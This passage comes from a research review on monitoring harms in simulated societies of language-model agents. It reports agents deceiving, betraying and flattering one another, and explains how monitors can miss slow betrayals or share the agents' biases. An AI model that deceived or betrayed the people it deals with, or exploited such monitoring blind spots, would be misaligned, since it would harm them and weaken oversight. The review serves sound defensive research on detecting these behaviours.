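- **Deception:** saying something that contradicts the agent's own private view or plan.
- **Misinformation:** saying something false about the town or another agent.
- **Betrayal:** harming an agent after agreeing to cooperate with it.
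- **Power-seeking:** gaining control or resources beyond what survival requires.
- **Self-preservation:** acting to avoid an imminent loss, such as starvation.
- **Sycophancy:** flattering a powerful or rich agent to win its favour.
- **Cooperation:** acting for mutual benefit.

The logs included the residents' private thoughts, so GPT-5 could compare their plans with their messages. In one example of deception, a resident invited another to join an attack on someone else, then attacked the resident it had invited.

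Endorsing power correlated with both betrayal and deception (0.87 each), while rejecting it correlated negatively with betrayal (−0.87) and deception (−0.97). Benevolence correlated with sycophancy (0.79). Endorsing power also correlated with cooperation (0.67). Zhang and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the labelling instructions count a proposal for a joint attack as cooperation, so some of the extra cooperation may have come from agents planning attacks together.

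Zhang and colleagues checked 30 windows by hand and found no errors. That is encouraging, but a sample of 30 would contain no errors about one time in 20 even if 9.5 per cent of all windows had one. The study's 312 runs lasted 46 days on average, which would make nearly 4,800 windows, so that error rate could affect several hundred. They also don't say whether they looked for behaviours that GPT-5 had missed.

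Betrayal is especially easy to miss in a three-day window. In one run without benevolence, a resident sent a gift to another resident to strengthen their alliance, then attacked that resident on day 24 with the message "Sorry, it's just business." If a promise and an attack are more than three days apart, GPT-5 can recognise the betrayal only if the residents mention their alliance again.

Every resident's instructions included sample messages, one of which invited a neighbour to join an attack, and noted that information in messages could be true or false. This makes it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that these behaviours emerged without additional instructions. It also conflicts with the PIMMUR principle of minimal control. The labels are still useful for comparing sets of values under the same prompts, but not for estimating how often agents would deceive each other without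 such hints. The researchers treat the counts as relative to a baseline, partly because GPT-4o and GPT-5 may share biases.

### Can statistics warn of a collapse?

Near a tipping point, many systems take longer to recover from small disturbances. Each day's deviation from the average then predicts the next day's more closely, so the correlation between successive days (the autocorrelation) rises. Zhang and colleagues measured an autocorrelation of 0.985 with no added values, 0.993 when half the residents rejected benevolence, 0.989 when half rejected power and 0.958 when half rejected tradition. The order of these results matches that of the estimated margins before collapse.

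The differences would be hard to use as a warning. If deviations shrank at a constant rate, they would take about 46 days to halve at a correlation of 0.985 and 99 days at 0.993, but the runs lasted at most 100 days. The runs also started with 3 to 33 residents, so part of the correlation probably comes from towns that were still growing or shrinking towards their usual size. The researchers calculated these figures afterwards, from runs that had not collapsed.

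*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses simple systems with several interacting variables and shows that early warning signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) studies statistics that need only one snapshot of a network, such as the variance or skewness of its members' states. These would suit simulated societies, where a program can record every agent's state at the same moment. Early warning signals can still be false, and some transitions occur without them.

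### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single score for the stability of a team of agents, the Agent Stability Index. It combines twelve measures in four categories: the consistency of responses ($R$), the use of tools ($T$), coordination between agents ($C$), and behavioural boundaries ($B$), which cover the length of outputs, new types of error and how often people intervene. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and each category is the average of three measures. The index is

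$$ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B.$$

The agents' first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. After that, a program calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Rath projected how agents drift by modelling 847 workflows, with behaviour meant to resemble that of GPT-4 and Claude, and did not observe deployed systems. A few passages in the paper could suggest otherwise, such as one that describes the data as coming from financial services. In the projection, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and affected nearly half of agents by 600. It was accompanied by a fall in task success from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent. The drift rates depend on the model's assumptions and should not be cited as evidence about real agents.

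Good scores in some categories of the index can also hide a very low score in another. If coordination fell to 0 and every other category stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm would not go off because it requires a score below 0.75. Rath gives no reason for the weights and no formula for converting the raw measures, such as the edit distance between two sequences of tool calls, to a scale from 0 to 1.

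The index also measures change, which is a poor proxy for harm. A team that was prejudiced from its first interaction onward would count as stable. Worse, one coordination measure rises when more decisions are nearly unanimous, so a group that settles on a biased consensus could improve its score. The twelve measures could be helpful as separate charts, as long as researchers also directly measure the harms they care about.

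### How many alarms are right?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a run produces 10,000 windows, of which 50 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 per cent of the harmful windows and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It then flags 45 harmful windows and 199 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
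| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 alarms are correct, or 18 per cent. This share depends on how common harm is as well as on how good the detector is. If 1,000 windows were harmful, the same detector would raise 1,080 alarms and 900 of them would be correct, or 83 per cent.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes its mistakes independently and examines only the 244 flagged windows. On average it confirms 40.5 of the 45 real cases and 4 of the 199 false ones, so 91 per cent of the remaining alarms are right. However, the two checks together miss an average of 9.5 harmful windows, compared with 5 for the first check alone.

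This improvement depends on the two checks making errors independently. If the same features caused errors in both, and the second check confirmed half of the false alarms, about 140 alarms would remain and only 29 per cent would be correct.

Language models often do make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The value of $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ is

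$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once. Many of the items were ones on which people also disagree, so models might be more independent on clearer cases.

Using a different model, or even a different kind of model, may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and models built specifically for grading tend to be wrong in the same places. Agreement between checks is also a poor test of their quality because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points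 out, errors that the checks consistently share don't produce contradictions between them.

A monitor can share the agents' biases. If a society drifts towards an opinion that is also the monitor's default, the monitor may treat that opinion as neutral and not flag it. The best second check therefore uses different evidence. Emergence AI, for example, checked its agents' claims of poverty against account balances in the town's records, which a language model's bias cannot change. Where no such record exists, a person can review the flagged windows, ideally without seeing the monitor's verdict.

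### Finding the cause afterwards

Once a harm is confirmed, researchers can repeat the run with one ingredient removed.

| Change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Agents don't see each other's messages | Whether the harm needs interaction |
| The program clears each agent's memory every day | Whether it needs a shared history |
| One group's personas become the default persona | Whether that group contributes |
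| Another model plays the same personas | Whether it depends on the model |

Each version of the simulation needs several runs. If the harm appears in 6 of 10 ordinary runs and 3 of 10 runs without memory, that is weak evidence that memory matters, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. An ingredient may also matter even if the harm persists without it. If two groups of personas can each start a feud, removing only one group won't prevent it, so the researcher has to remove both to see their effect.

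Chidichimo applied the same logic to single messages. Let $M$ be all the messages an agent saw before a decision and $h$ a measure of how strongly a given set of messages favours the prohibited action over the permitted one. For message $i$,

$$\text{necessity} = h(M) - h(M \text{ without } i), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = h(i \text{ alone}) - h(\text{no messages}).$$

A message may be sufficient for an agent's decision but not necessary, because another message contains much the same information. It may also be necessary but not sufficient, because the agent needs a fact from another message as well before it acts. The method uses scores for necessity and sufficiency to shortlist messages, tests combinations of up to eight, and picks the smallest set whose removal takes away most of the support for the decision. The researcher then deletes that set and has the agent decide again.

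In 1,670 conversations with planted messages, deleting the chosen set reduced violations from 93 to 6 per cent. Deleting only the most necessary message left violations at 45 per cent, and deleting the same number of messages at random left them at 88 per cent. The gap was widest when any one of three messages could cause the violation. In those conversations, deleting one message left violations at 99 per cent, while deleting the chosen set reduced them to 10 per cent.

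Repetition was also the most common pattern when agents wrote their own messages. In the audit-log task, Chidichimo analysed 485 violations and classed 61 per cent as redundant, so a moderator who removed only the worst message would often have changed nothing. Deleting an average of 2.7 messages cut violations from 98 to 9 per cent and raised correct decisions about whether to release the software from 20 to 79 per cent.

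The method identifies the information that supports a decision, but doesn't judge whether the decision was bad. Chidichimo also tried it on recorded games of Among Us, in which players vote to expel hidden impostors. Deleting the information it identified reduced correct votes against a particular impostor from 92 to 54 per cent. The method works best when researchers can read a model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

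### A monitoring procedure

A research team can combine these methods in six steps. The details below are for a month-long simulated forum, but most apply to other societies of agents.

1. **Define harm before the first run.** The team lists the events that count and says who could be hurt. Hostile posts in a closed simulation may be accurate, so they are a reason to compare the agents with survey data. A password posted on a public site is a reason to stop at once. Without a list, it is too easy to decide afterwards that whatever happened was the thing to look for.

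2. **Run harmless baselines.** These use the same agents, group size and length, but a subject or set of rewards that gives no reason for harm. Chidichimo paired harmful conversations with harmless versions in this way. To set an alarm that goes off in about one harmless run in 20, the team needs at least 20 such runs, and more would give a steadier threshold. If that costs too much, shorter runs are better than none, though they won't reveal how the measures behave late in the month.

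3. **Track averages, spread and subgroups.** The average opinion can stay the same while a forum splits into two camps, but the standard deviation will rise. An average can also hide a small group's experience. If 20 per cent of replies to one group are abusive, and that group receives a twentieth of all replies, the overall rate could still be only 2 per cent. For networks, the team should use measures that correct for the size of each group, as the Chirper data showed.

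4. **Set thresholds for all the measures together.** With 20 independent measures that each give a false alarm on one day in 20, at least one would go off on 64 per cent of harmless days. It is better to convert each measure to a common scale, record the largest value in each baseline run and set the alarm by those maximums. The baselines also have to resemble the real conditions. Chidichimo set thresholds on neutral episodes and then applied them where agents were under pressure or had incentives to break a rule. GPT-6 Astra caught 1 per cent of those violations in advance and Gemini 4 Argon 66 per cent. An alarm based on the deciding model's own probabilities caught 81 per cent.

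5. **Test the monitor with planted cases.** In the false-alarm example, 5 harmful windows are hidden among 9,756 that the detector passed. A reviewer picking windows at random would have to read nearly 2,000 to expect to find one. It is much quicker to insert known examples into copies of the logs, including slow betrayals and one-sided decisions made up of polite messages, and count how many the monitor finds.

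6. **Decide who pauses the run.** One named person should have the authority to stop it, preferably someone whose own results don't depend on finishing. For harm that could reach real people, such as leaked passwords or attacks on outside systems, the program should pause automatically and wait for that person. For harm inside a closed simulation, a review within a day is usually enough, and stopping at every alarm would ruin most runs. The program should save the agents' memories and the state of the environment at regular intervals, so that the team can resume after a false alarm or rerun the last few days with one ingredient removed. Any remedy, such as the reminder about other people's feelings that Hashemi and Macy tested, needs a comparison run without it.
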